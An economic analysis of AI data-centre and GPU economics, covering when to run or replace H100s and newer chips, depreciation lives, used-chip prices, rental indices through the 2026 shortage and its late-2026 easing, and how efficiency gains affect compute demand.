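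Finished buildings are harder to adapt. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 GPUs accounts for about 150 kilowatts of a site's power, including cooling, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts its footprint at less than one square metre. Halls built for ordinary servers usually supply about 10 kilowatts a rack and use air cooling. David Rosenthal, an early Nvidia engineer, writes in *Depreciation* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, that new AI systems have been kept out of older data centres because they need heavier power distribution and cooling. He presumes that the next few generations of chips will fit today's newest buildings. If rack power keeps rising instead, owners will have to replace much of the cooling and electrical plant, which Bernstein puts at nearly a third of a site's purchase price.

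Location also limits who might rent a data centre. A lab can train a model or answer chatbot requests from a remote campus, but an ordinary company usually wants its computing close to the data it already keeps with a cloud provider. The owner of a gigawatt campus far from other data centres therefore has few possible tenants besides the large labs and hyperscalers.

### When to keep an installed GPU running

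An owner is better off keeping an installed GPU on as long as the rent exceeds its running cost, because switching it off would save only that cost. The table applies this rule to the H100, the Nvidia chip that most labs bought in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis puts the price of an eight-GPU server at about $250,000, including its share of networking and storage, and the GPU rental company Spheron says it draws about 10 kilowatts under load. The capital recovery factors, electricity price and other operating costs come from Epoch AI, and the building cost comes from JLL. The calculations are based on the assumptions that cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to the power draw and that the owner sells every hour.

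| H100 cost | Per GPU-hour | Saved by switching off? |
|---|---|---|
| Server, networking and storage | $0.86 | No |
| Building and electrical plant | $0.21 | No |
| Electricity, including cooling | $0.13 | Yes |
| Staff, repairs and tax | $0.07 | Mostly |
| **Full cost** | **$1.27** | |
| **Running cost** | **$0.20** | |

The gap between 20 cents and $1.27 is wide because capital makes up most of the cost of a GPU. SemiAnalysis contrasts this with ordinary servers, where several other costs matter more.

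The threshold is higher for companies that rent space for their machines in someone else's building (colocation). *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the cash cost of running an A100, the H100's 2020 predecessor, at about 40 cents an hour, nearly all of it for colocation. For a small operator with a single H100 server, the cost breakdown in CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* comes to about 83 cents per GPU-hour before depreciation and the cost of capital. When their space leases run out, these companies will switch off their machines at GPU rental prices that an owner with its own building would accept. The landlord is then left with an empty hall, so a glut of GPUs can lead to a glut of data-centre space.

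A data centre that must pay for 85 per cent of the power it reserves, as in Ohio, saves little by shutting down, so its owner will accept a lower rent than it otherwise would.

*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the rent on an old rack as moving between a floor and a ceiling. The floor depends on the owner's poor alternative of leaving the rack switched off, and the ceiling is what the customer would pay to produce the same computing itself. A test in *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the ceiling. Running the open-weight model LLaMA-70B, eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips produced 1.9 times as many tokens per second as eight H100s. Using the paper's price of $600,000 for a B200 server, the same arithmetic puts the full cost of a B200 at about $2.60 an hour. A customer who could easily get B200s should therefore pay no more than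 about $1.40 for an hour on an H100.

One-year contracts for H100s cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, about 40 per cent of that rent reflected the shortage of newer chips and could disappear even with every machine in use. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, since Cao and colleagues tested the B200 with a newer version of the software.

### When power is scarce

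A site with no spare power may have to remove an old GPU to make room for a new one, even though the old one still earns more than its running cost. Suppose that the old chip earns w dollars for each kilowatt-hour it uses, that the new chip does g times as much work per kilowatt-hour, and that the new chip's purchase price comes to k dollars per kilowatt-hour over its life. Other costs per kilowatt are about the same for both, so replacement pays when

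w × (g − 1) > k

That is, the extra work from the same electricity has to pay for the new chip.

CloudRift's electricity costs imply that a B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, compared with 10 for the H100 server. At a price of $600,000, k is about $1.17. Cao and colleagues' test then gives a g of 1.3. Newer chips can gain much more on larger models, so the table also shows higher values of g.

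| Work per kilowatt-hour, new chip against H100 | H100 rent above which replacement pays |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (the LLaMA-70B test) | about $4.40 an hour |
| 2 times | about $1.50 |
| 3 times | about $0.70 |

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy goes further, arguing in *AI Chip Lifespans* that once Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, is plentiful, running H100s where power is limited becomes "untenable at any rental price". The calculation supports him if the new chips do at least twice as much work per kilowatt-hour, but at the measured gain of 1.3 times it favours keeping the H100s. The case for keeping them will be weaker against Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia says Vera Rubin can cut the cost per token to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's, according to Dujmovic in *AI's Buildout Has a Collateral Problem*.

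Under this rule, high rents hasten the removal of old chips, because each kilowatt becomes too valuable to use on an inefficient machine. A shortage would therefore push old GPUs out of the best sites. In a glut, they would run there for longer, because rents would be too low to justify buying new ones.

Owners do not always follow the rule. For an A100, the LLaMA test gives a replacement threshold of about 80 cents an hour, and A100s still rent for $1.02 to $1.58. Yet CoreWeave has rented some out until 2029. Owners may keep old chips because new ones are hard to obtain or cannot be cooled in the old building, or because a customer has software that already works on the old ones.

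### How long a GPU stays useful

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accuses the hyperscalers of hiding how fast their chips lose value. A company spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use it, so assuming a longer life raises the profit it reports each year. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports his estimate that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia releases new products every 12 to 18 months, and Burry thinks chips really last only two or three years.

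The companies did lengthen their assumptions shortly before and during the boom. Rosenthal quotes The Economist's list:

| Company | Assumed life of servers |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | from four years to six in 2022 |
| Alphabet | from four to six in 2023 |
| Amazon | from five to six in 2024, then back to five for some equipment in 2025 |
| Oracle | from five to six in 2024 |
| Meta | from five to five and a half in 2025 |

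Amazon's partial reversal cut its operating profit for 2025 by $700 million, about 1 per cent. The Economist estimated that a three-year life for all five companies' servers would take $780 billion off their combined market value, if investors kept paying the same multiple of profit.

Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years because they use it that long. CoreWeave pointed to its five-year contracts and to A100s and H100s that, according to Dujmovic, had kept about 95 per cent of their value. Given the price of used A100s, that figure presumably refers to the rent on renewed contracts rather than to resale value. SiliconANGLE also defends a six-year schedule, arguing that companies can move old training chips to inference and then to internal work.

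In November 2026 Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, said that rents for some older GPUs were rising as newer ones arrived. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (Hopper is the H100's generation), but he was wrong, at least while the shortage lasted. Duprey points out that Vera Rubin's arrival could still ease the shortage and weaken demand for old chips.

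### Wear

Few GPUs wear out within six years. Zeoli reports that Delta, a University of Illinois cluster, needed only six cards physically replaced among 448 A100s monitored for 895 days and 608 H100s monitored for 146 days. That is 0.36 per cent of the A100s and 0.82 per cent of the H100s a year. An often-quoted failure rate of 9 per cent a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 and counts interruptions, most of which a restart would fix.

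Delta's GPUs were not heavily used, however. Its A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s about a fifth of the time (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*). Better evidence for heavily used chips comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 of the older V100s at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4 per cent of them had a serious memory error.

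The equipment around the chips fails more often than the chips do. Cao and colleagues ran 128 used V100s for a year and had to replace one GPU, five processors and two network cards. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites IBM's report of hardware failures at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, many of which the vendor had to repair. Failures are also more disruptive in large jobs. Cui and colleagues estimate that a big system with Delta's reliability would need 5 to 20 per cent more machines than the work requires. A new tenant of an old site should allow for these failures in the rent it offers.

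The large clouds keep chips in service for seven to nine years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired its V100s after about eight years, though the chips in both cases still worked.

### Second-hand prices

Cao and colleagues also collected second-hand prices, which they fitted to the curve

P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t/τ)^β)

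where P₀ is the launch price and t is the chip's age in months. For the A100, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66. A β above 1 means that the price falls faster as the chip ages. By this curve an A100 keeps about 73 per cent of its price for four years and then loses most of the rest in two. The price data start only when the chips are three or four years old, so the early part of the curve is largely a guess.

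| Chip | Price when new | Used price, March 2026 | Share left | Share left on a six-year straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2018) | $10,000 | $60 | 0.6% | 0% |
| A100, smaller version (2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 16% | 3% |
| H100, bought in early 2024 | about $32,000 | $18,500 | 58% | about 65% |

These prices fit the six-year assumption much better than Burry's two or three years. But they are prices for single cards and small batches during a shortage, and a lender selling 100,000 chips at once would get less. Kshirsagar thinks a robust resale market is an illusion, because a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling, networking and staff. Most of the companies that have all of these would be selling chips themselves.

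Old V100 cards cost only $60 each, but they are worth buying mainly for small models or where power is very cheap. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 for $32,000, about the price of one new H100, but it needs around 40 times as much electricity per token as a B200 to run LLaMA-70B. At American electricity prices, electricity alone costs 20 cents per million tokens on the V100s, while the total cost on used A100s is 7 cents, including the purchase price spread over three years.

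### What the assumed life does to profits

A GPU's useful life matters most to a buyer who missed the high rents of 2023. Suppose a company pays $31,250 for an H100 and its share of the server and network, rents it out 70 per cent of the time and spends 40 cents an hour running it. The table shows the company's gain or loss after subtracting the purchase price, before interest.

| Rent | Chip lasts three years | Chip lasts six years |
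|---|---|---|
| Stays at $2.35 an hour | +$4,600 | +$40,500 |
| Falls 18% a year from $2.35, as the A100's did | −$2,700 | +$9,800 |

If rents fall and the chip lasts six years, the buyer earns about 11 per cent a year, just under the 12 per cent that Gartner treats as the minimum. If Burry is right about how long the chip lasts, the buyer loses money.

Zeoli thinks six years is a fair life for a GPU, and that both sides are missing the real problem, which is that companies charge the same depreciation every year for a machine that earns most of its money early. An H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 would bring in about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. While companies keep adding GPUs, most of their chips are young and profitable, so depreciation looks small relative to the cash they bring in. He calculates that depreciation takes 31 per cent of that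 cash when the stock of chips grows by 50 per cent a year, and 40 per cent when the stock stops growing. A hyperscaler's margins would therefore shrink if it stopped expanding, even if all its machines stayed rented.

Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that rents and used prices cannot settle whether the accounts are right. He distinguishes a chip's value in use (what it earns inside the company) from its exit value (what a buyer would pay). For a chip that ranks Meta's advertisements, the exit value can be far below the value in use, because nobody else needs that system. Outsiders cannot see value in use, so they have to trust management's estimate. When a company fails, however, its creditors receive the exit value.

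### The comparison with mining hardware

Rosenthal bases his pessimism about GPUs on Bitcoin-mining machines. Mining companies wrote off their machines over five years, but researchers estimated a profitable life of only about 16 months. New machines used far less electricity for the same calculation, and an old one became scrap once the coins it earned no longer paid for its power. Rosenthal expects the same to happen to AI chips once the companies that run them need to earn a return.

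Rosenthal applies this to a loan. A borrower receives its GPUs six months after a new generation appears and defaults a year later. The lender, assuming a five-year life, values them at 80 per cent of the purchase price. He thinks a buyer would offer about 20 per cent, because the next generation is only six months away.

The comparison with Bitcoin mining exaggerates the danger. Bitcoin pays out a fixed number of new coins however many machines are mining, so each new machine takes income from the old ones, whereas cheaper computing can attract more AI users. Electricity is the main cost of mining but only about a tenth of the full cost of an H100, so rents can fall much further before the owner switches it off. Used H100s keep 58 per cent of their value after two years, far more than the 20 per cent Rosenthal gives after one. His figure is still a reasonable warning about a glut, when anyone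 who wants the new generation can get it.

### What stops one firm from using another's machines

Most AI software is written for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. Engineers need months to make a model run fast on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, so the likely next users of the TPUs in the Broadcom deals are Google, its cloud customers and the few labs that already know the chip. Lenders have almost no second-hand TPU prices to go by. Nvidia's old chips also lose software support, as the V100 did when Nvidia dropped it from new versions of CUDA in August 2025.

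Even with the right software, a lab may find that the machines are wired for another purpose. Mixed chip generations at Colossus 1 hindered xAI's training much more than Anthropic's inference. Cao and colleagues show that inference can also be adapted to need less communication between GPUs. Standard software splits each layer of a model across several GPUs, which then have to exchange data constantly. They had to write their own program, which gives each V100 GPU at least one whole layer and passes only the finished result to the next card. This needs about 3 gigabytes a second between cards, a hundredth of what the V100's own links can carry.

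A cluster built for training can also run inference, though the new tenant barely uses the fast network the owner paid for. Converting an inference cluster to training is expensive because it requires new networking.

Contracts and export controls can also stop a data centre's owner from selling or renting its hardware to others. The GPU cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale have credit agreements that forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A struggling company with such an agreement would need its lenders' consent to raise cash by selling machines. American export controls cover retired GPUs sold abroad, according to the Compute Law Blog, and can affect rentals too. Oracle dropped a proposed $7 billion lease of up to 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised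 concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use* (2026). Chinese companies are among the most obvious buyers of surplus computing, so excluding them would worsen a glut elsewhere.

### Leaders with their own chips

Google and Amazon, the hyperscalers with the best-established chips of their own, would often want a failed rival's power connection more than its GPUs. They avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin by using their own chips, and their engineers have already tuned their models to run on those chips. If the power supply is the limit, a rival's old H100s would use power that could run new TPUs or Trainium chips.

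Companies that prefer their own chips would still use GPUs if the price were low enough. Installed GPUs are so cheap to run that a bankrupt lab's creditors could offer them for much less than the full cost of new in-house chips. Google and Amazon also rent GPUs to cloud customers whose software needs them. During the 2026 shortage, even Google, which has been building its own chips the longest, was renting GPUs from SpaceX.

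### Microsoft's exit from Oracle's cloud

By November 2026, during a GPU shortage, Microsoft had declined to renew a contract for AI computing from Oracle and had spent months turning off the working GPUs it rented, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). They said Microsoft made the decision because the servers used older Nvidia chips and no longer met its specifications. Neither company has confirmed the decision.

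The contract dated from November 2023 and supplied inference for conversational searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Old chips are supposed to be able to take over inference, but at least one large buyer with newer machines preferred to do without them. This weakens the idea that every training chip can easily be reused for inference.

Microsoft had other reasons to cut back. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's report, Microsoft had promised more than $80 billion to outside cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, and some of its managers were unhappy with the neoclouds' high prices and late deliveries. Microsoft had withdrawn from projects it considered risky and was debating whether to sign more neocloud contracts. In June, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft didn't walk away from a $3 billion cloud deal*,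 Oracle denied a report that a separate $3 billion deal had collapsed over security and compliance.

Oracle replied that demand remained strong, including for older GPUs. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, had told analysts in September that GPUs up for renewal that quarter were renewed or resold at 20 per cent above their previous contracts, and that 97.9 per cent of Oracle's GPUs were in use (Kovar, 2026, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*). If Oracle resold Microsoft's old servers on those terms, it lost nothing when Microsoft left.

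Oracle's figures cover a fairly small and favourable sample. Contracts for 35,000 GPUs, held by 59 customers, came up for renewal in one quarter of 2026, according to C114's *2026财年甲骨文累计向客户交付算力超12亿瓦* (2026). Oracle delivered more than 300,000 new GPUs in the following quarter. Bloomberg reports that the GPUs in the renewed contracts were about four years old, so customers had probably agreed the original prices in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the rush for GPUs.

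Microsoft signed in late 2023, near the peak in prices, when an H100 had recently rented for more than $8 an hour. An owner with contracts from that year could find new customers for every machine and still earn much less. Oracle has not said who will use the capacity that Microsoft gave up, or at what price.

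## Compute prices, efficiency gains and demand

An owner who loses a tenant has to rent the machines out again at the market price, which can change quickly. An hour on a B200 GPU cost $2.31 in early March 2026 and almost $10 in early November. Prices fall when companies install more GPUs than customers need. More efficient software has a less certain effect, because it reduces the computing needed for each task but also makes AI cheaper, which may attract enough new work to keep the machines busy.

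### Rents from 2023 to the 2026 shortage

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute every month to find the price of a one-year H100 contract. It also calculates a composite price from this survey and the prices that cloud companies and marketplaces list. The table gives both prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, in dollars per GPU-hour.

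| Period | Composite price | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

H100s were scarce in 2023, but their composite rental price more than halved over the next two years as cloud companies installed more of them and competed for customers. The hourly price on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most observers had expected prices to keep falling once the newer Blackwell chips arrived.

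Part of the increase came from demand. Programmers took up AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which work through many steps and use far more tokens than a chat, and people generated more images and video. Supply also tightened. Memory chips became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. By March SemiAnalysis could find almost no H100s, H200s or B200s to rent for any length of time. Customers were paying $14 an hour for B200s at Amazon, and some tenants had begun to sublet parts of their clusters.

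### What the indices measure

The composite price hardly moved during the shortage, although one-year contracts became almost 40 per cent more expensive. The composite probably missed the increase because it relies heavily on large cloud companies' list prices for on-demand rental, which they seldom change. When demand rises, these companies sell out before they raise prices, so the share of machines in use is a better guide to on-demand rental demand than the price.

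Other indices use different data. CF Benchmarks, which publishes reference prices for financial products, uses approved providers' listed on-demand prices. Ornn, another price tracker, uses prices negotiated between data centres and customers, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. Ornn's index therefore reacts faster, but its published figures cover short rentals, while most compute is sold under multi-year contracts.

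Prices depend heavily on contract length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the yearly revenue per megawatt that data-centre companies earn on contracts of different lengths. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300s, the successor to the GB200, so these revenues can be converted into a rough price per GPU-hour.

| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rough price per GPU-hour |
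|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40m | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after a first period (SpaceX, estimated by the bank HSBC) | $22–50m | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20m | over $4.80 |
| Five years (Nscale, average) | $13.45m | $3.20 |
| Five years (IREN to Microsoft) | $9.7m | $2.30 |

The cost of building, spread over five years, is $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt a year. An owner with a five-year contract may therefore earn only a little more than the full cost, while an owner who rents by the month earns several times as much. News reports mostly quote the short-term price, and a fall in that price immediately hurts only companies that depend on short rentals.

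### The fall from October 2026

Short-term rents kept rising through the summer of 2026. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, tracked Ornn's B200 price from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. He found that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a price jump. He treats this as a correlation. A growing market has so many model releases that some would coincide with price rises by chance.

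Rents began to fall in the autumn, starting with the newest of the three chips in the table below. The November figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), which republishes a Chinese financial newswire's report. The peak prices are calculated from the size of each fall, and the April price of the H200 is calculated from the gap Tunguz reports between it and the B200.

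| Chip | Late April | Peak | About 24 November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $3.15 | about $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $4.95 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | – | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

The fall reversed only part of the summer's increase. The B200 index was still 48 per cent higher in late November than in late August, and the H200 rented for twice its April price. By 28 November the B200 had risen 4.7 per cent in a week to $9.52, and the H100 and H200 had also risen, while the B300 had fallen another 5.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

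In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for large clusters. Small customers had been paying a premium because they had no alternative, and the cut removed it.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below Ornn's market price. At that rent the cluster would earn $2.2 billion a year if SpaceX rented out every hour, about 6 per cent of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX at full delivery. Losing this lease would therefore cost SpaceX little. The $5 rent is still far above the H200's April price, and the discount mainly suggests SpaceX expects H200 rents to be lower in 2027.

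According to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed the price cut or the H200 decision, and Anthropic's reason for the decision is unknown. 卜 reports that Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX lease would not run beyond the middle of 2027, but Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more, and that Google wanted more too.

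In early December SemiAnalysis reported that prices for longer B300 and GB300 contracts had also fallen, by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall it had recorded for most of these contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

Musk answered that there were now two markets, with clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer becoming cheaper and large clusters with fast networks becoming more expensive, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) also reports. He has an interest in both claims, because SpaceX rents out large clusters and was looking for smaller amounts of capacity to run its own model, Grok. He wanted only GB300s that were already running, so that SpaceX could use the rest of Colossus 2 for training. SpaceX therefore has plenty of uses for compute, even though it rents machines to rivals.

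### Why rents fell

New supply best explains the timing. For most of 2026 the big labs and hyperscalers took nearly all new GPUs on five-year contracts, so almost no capacity was available for less than three years. That changed late in the year. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia is bringing more than 600 megawatts to market with partners such as Firmus and GMI, mostly for one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, partly for short rentals. A customer could already book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. Few customers would sign a long contract at $15 an hour in November when they could wait three months for a lower price.

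The price of the B300, the newest of the three chips, fell most, which also suggests new supply. If customers had simply been abandoning old machines, the H200's price would have fallen most. SemiAnalysis adds that the volume of rentals rose as the contract price fell, whereas a fall in demand would normally reduce both.

Michael Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, quotes a June estimate by JPMorgan that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. The total includes Google's TPUs and counts small and large chips equally, so it is a poor measure of computing power. Even so, a customer who signs a two-year lease now should expect far more competition among providers before it ends.

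SemiAnalysis forecasts that spending on AI chips will fall 28 per cent in 2028, to $758 billion, according to 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). That implies spending of about $1.05 trillion in 2027. The fall would hurt Nvidia badly but do little to relieve landlords. Epoch AI finds that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so $758 billion in 2028 would buy only about 6 per cent less computing power than $1.05 trillion in 2027, and the world's stock of compute would still grow quickly.

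The American rule on remote access by Chinese companies added a smaller amount of capacity. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that landlords with about 300 megawatts of capacity lost their overseas tenants and are looking for new ones. That could power about 144,000 GB300s, under 1 per cent of the chips that JPMorgan expects makers to ship in 2026. Prices for all three chips in Ornn's index had also peaked before the rule took effect, although landlords may have acted earlier if they saw it coming. The rule may matter more over several years, because it removes Chinese labs as customers for American chips abroad.

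Leading labs have also been moving to other chips. Anthropic's TPU leases and its planned move away from short-term capacity could explain why it gave up the H200s, but they do little to explain the fall in B300 rents. Anthropic was also still increasing its total spending on compute.

There are also signs of weaker demand, mainly among smaller customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups appear to have rented too much. Drawing on the second report, Faisal (2026) writes in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that these companies signed long contracts during the shortage and now have machines idle between training runs. One of them, which earns tens of millions of dollars a month, is reselling its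 spare hours. This is the over-ordering that Wang and Chen warned of. It made the shortage look worse, and the resales now make the recovery in supply look larger.

Companies that sell hardware and compute, and so benefit from the boom, deny that demand is weakening. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and CoreWeave's chief executive also says that demand is growing faster than the industry can build. In November, however, a head of trading at Goldman Sachs named oversupply as the biggest medium-term risk, ahead of power and permits. SemiAnalysis does not think the market has peaked. It assumes a price of about $12 an hour for a GB300 in its forecasts, so SpaceX's reduced price is still consistent with them and new Blackwell projects remain profitable.

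Falling rents will hurt some landlords even before rents drop to the landlords' full cost. Smaller neoclouds depend on short rentals and borrow against their GPUs, and lower rents reduce how much lenders will advance on each one. Goldman Sachs reported in November that CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to a record low, and the financing arm of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it would not lend to specialised AI cloud start-ups. Tighter credit will eventually slow construction and support rents, but some neoclouds may fail first.

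### When cheaper AI uses more compute

More efficient models and software reduce the compute needed for each task. Whether they also reduce total compute depends on how much more AI people use when it becomes cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand (e), the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

If customers buy A × p^(−e) tasks at a price p, where A measures the size of the market, and each task needs c units of compute, then

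compute demand = c × A × p^(−e)

Suppose that an improvement halves c, and sellers halve the price as well. The number of tasks rises by a factor of 2^e, and each needs half as much compute, so compute demand changes by a factor of

½ × 2^e = 2^(e − 1)

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in tasks | Change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 0.8 | +74% | −13% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
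| 1.2 | +130% | +15% |
| 2 | +300% | +100% |

Small differences in e have a large effect on demand for compute. If e is 0.8, the improvement leaves 13 per cent of the world's compute idle, about the share that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If e is 1.2, data centres need 15 per cent more capacity. A tenfold gain in efficiency cuts demand for compute by 37 per cent if e is 0.8 and raises it by 58 per cent if e is 1.2.

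The optimistic case is named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine burned less, but steam power became cheap enough for many more mines and factories. Applied to AI, the claim is that every gain in efficiency will raise total demand for compute. This happens only if sellers pass the saving on to customers and the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Below that level, extra use offsets only part of the saving.

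Customers also have to respond in time. A company may take years to find new uses for cheap AI, rewrite its software and train its staff, so demand usually responds more strongly over five years than over five months. But a GPU loses most of its value within five years. If customers take four years to fill a data centre, the owner who built it may fail long before then, leaving a later owner to profit from the recovery.

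Even at an elasticity of 1.2, lower prices alone would not fill the data centres that companies are building. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If it triples again while compute per task halves, customers must buy six times as many tasks to use it all. Halving the price would lead them to buy 2.3 times as many at an elasticity of 1.2 and 1.7 times as many at 0.8. Better models, new users and new kinds of work would have to raise demand by a further factor of 2.6 or 3.4, respectively.

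Without that growth, rents would have to fall until the machines filled. If sellers passed on every cut in rent, rents would have to drop 55 per cent at an elasticity of 1.2 and 79 per cent at 0.8. A B200 that rented for $9.07 an hour in November would rent for about $4.10 or $1.90. The full cost of a B200 is about $2.60 an hour, so the owner would make money in the first case and lose it in the second, but would keep the machine on in both because its running cost is so low.

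Past growth has been much faster than this example requires. MacCarthy's figures imply that Google's token use grew about 18-fold a year between May 2024 and May 2026. Tokens are an imperfect measure of work, since an agent may use thousands of times as many as a chat, and some tokens take far less computing than others. But with growth that fast, no plausible correction would show a shortage of customers. The risk is that growth slows suddenly after companies have ordered chips for the next three years.

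### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model underneath R1 cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This excluded the cost of buying the chips, the research and the failed experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors concluded that labs would need fewer GPUs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied on social media by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it.

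Companies went on to buy far more compute. Epoch reports that the hyperscalers raised their capital spending by about 70 per cent in 2025 and that newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. H100 rents did not support Nadella's argument until later. One-year contracts stayed at about $1.80–2.10 an hour through the first half of 2025, fell to $1.45–1.95 by October, and began to rise only in 2026, a year after DeepSeek's release.

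Investors who sold Nvidia's shares that day underestimated how much compute labs would buy, but the episode is weak evidence for the Jevons claim because nobody knows how much companies would have bought in 2025 without DeepSeek. The hyperscalers had planned much of their 2025 spending before R1 appeared. Models like R1 also use more tokens per request because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Programmers began to rely on AI agents because the models had become better as well as cheaper.

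Training also responds to efficiency gains differently from inference, where customers decide how much to use. Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that labs put the savings from cheaper training into smarter models, because those are worth so much to them. A lab that fixes its training budget in dollars has an elasticity of exactly 1, so when an improvement doubles what a GPU-hour achieves, the lab trains a model twice as demanding on the same number of machines. Efficiency gains are therefore unlikely to empty training clusters while labs keep competing.

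### Token prices and volumes in 2026

Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that customers paid less for tokens in 2026 while labs and start-ups paid more for GPUs. In Ornn's data, the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million between late August and late November, while the rent for a B200 GPU rose 48 per cent.

A lab that rented at market prices and kept the same margin would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to do this. Better software alone is unlikely to have achieved that in three months. Anthropic gets most of its compute under long-term contracts at older prices, and its customers may have moved to its cheaper models or used more of the tokens that cost little to process. It may also have accepted a lower margin. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* blends the prices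 of leading and open-weight models into one rate, so it can fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts its prices.

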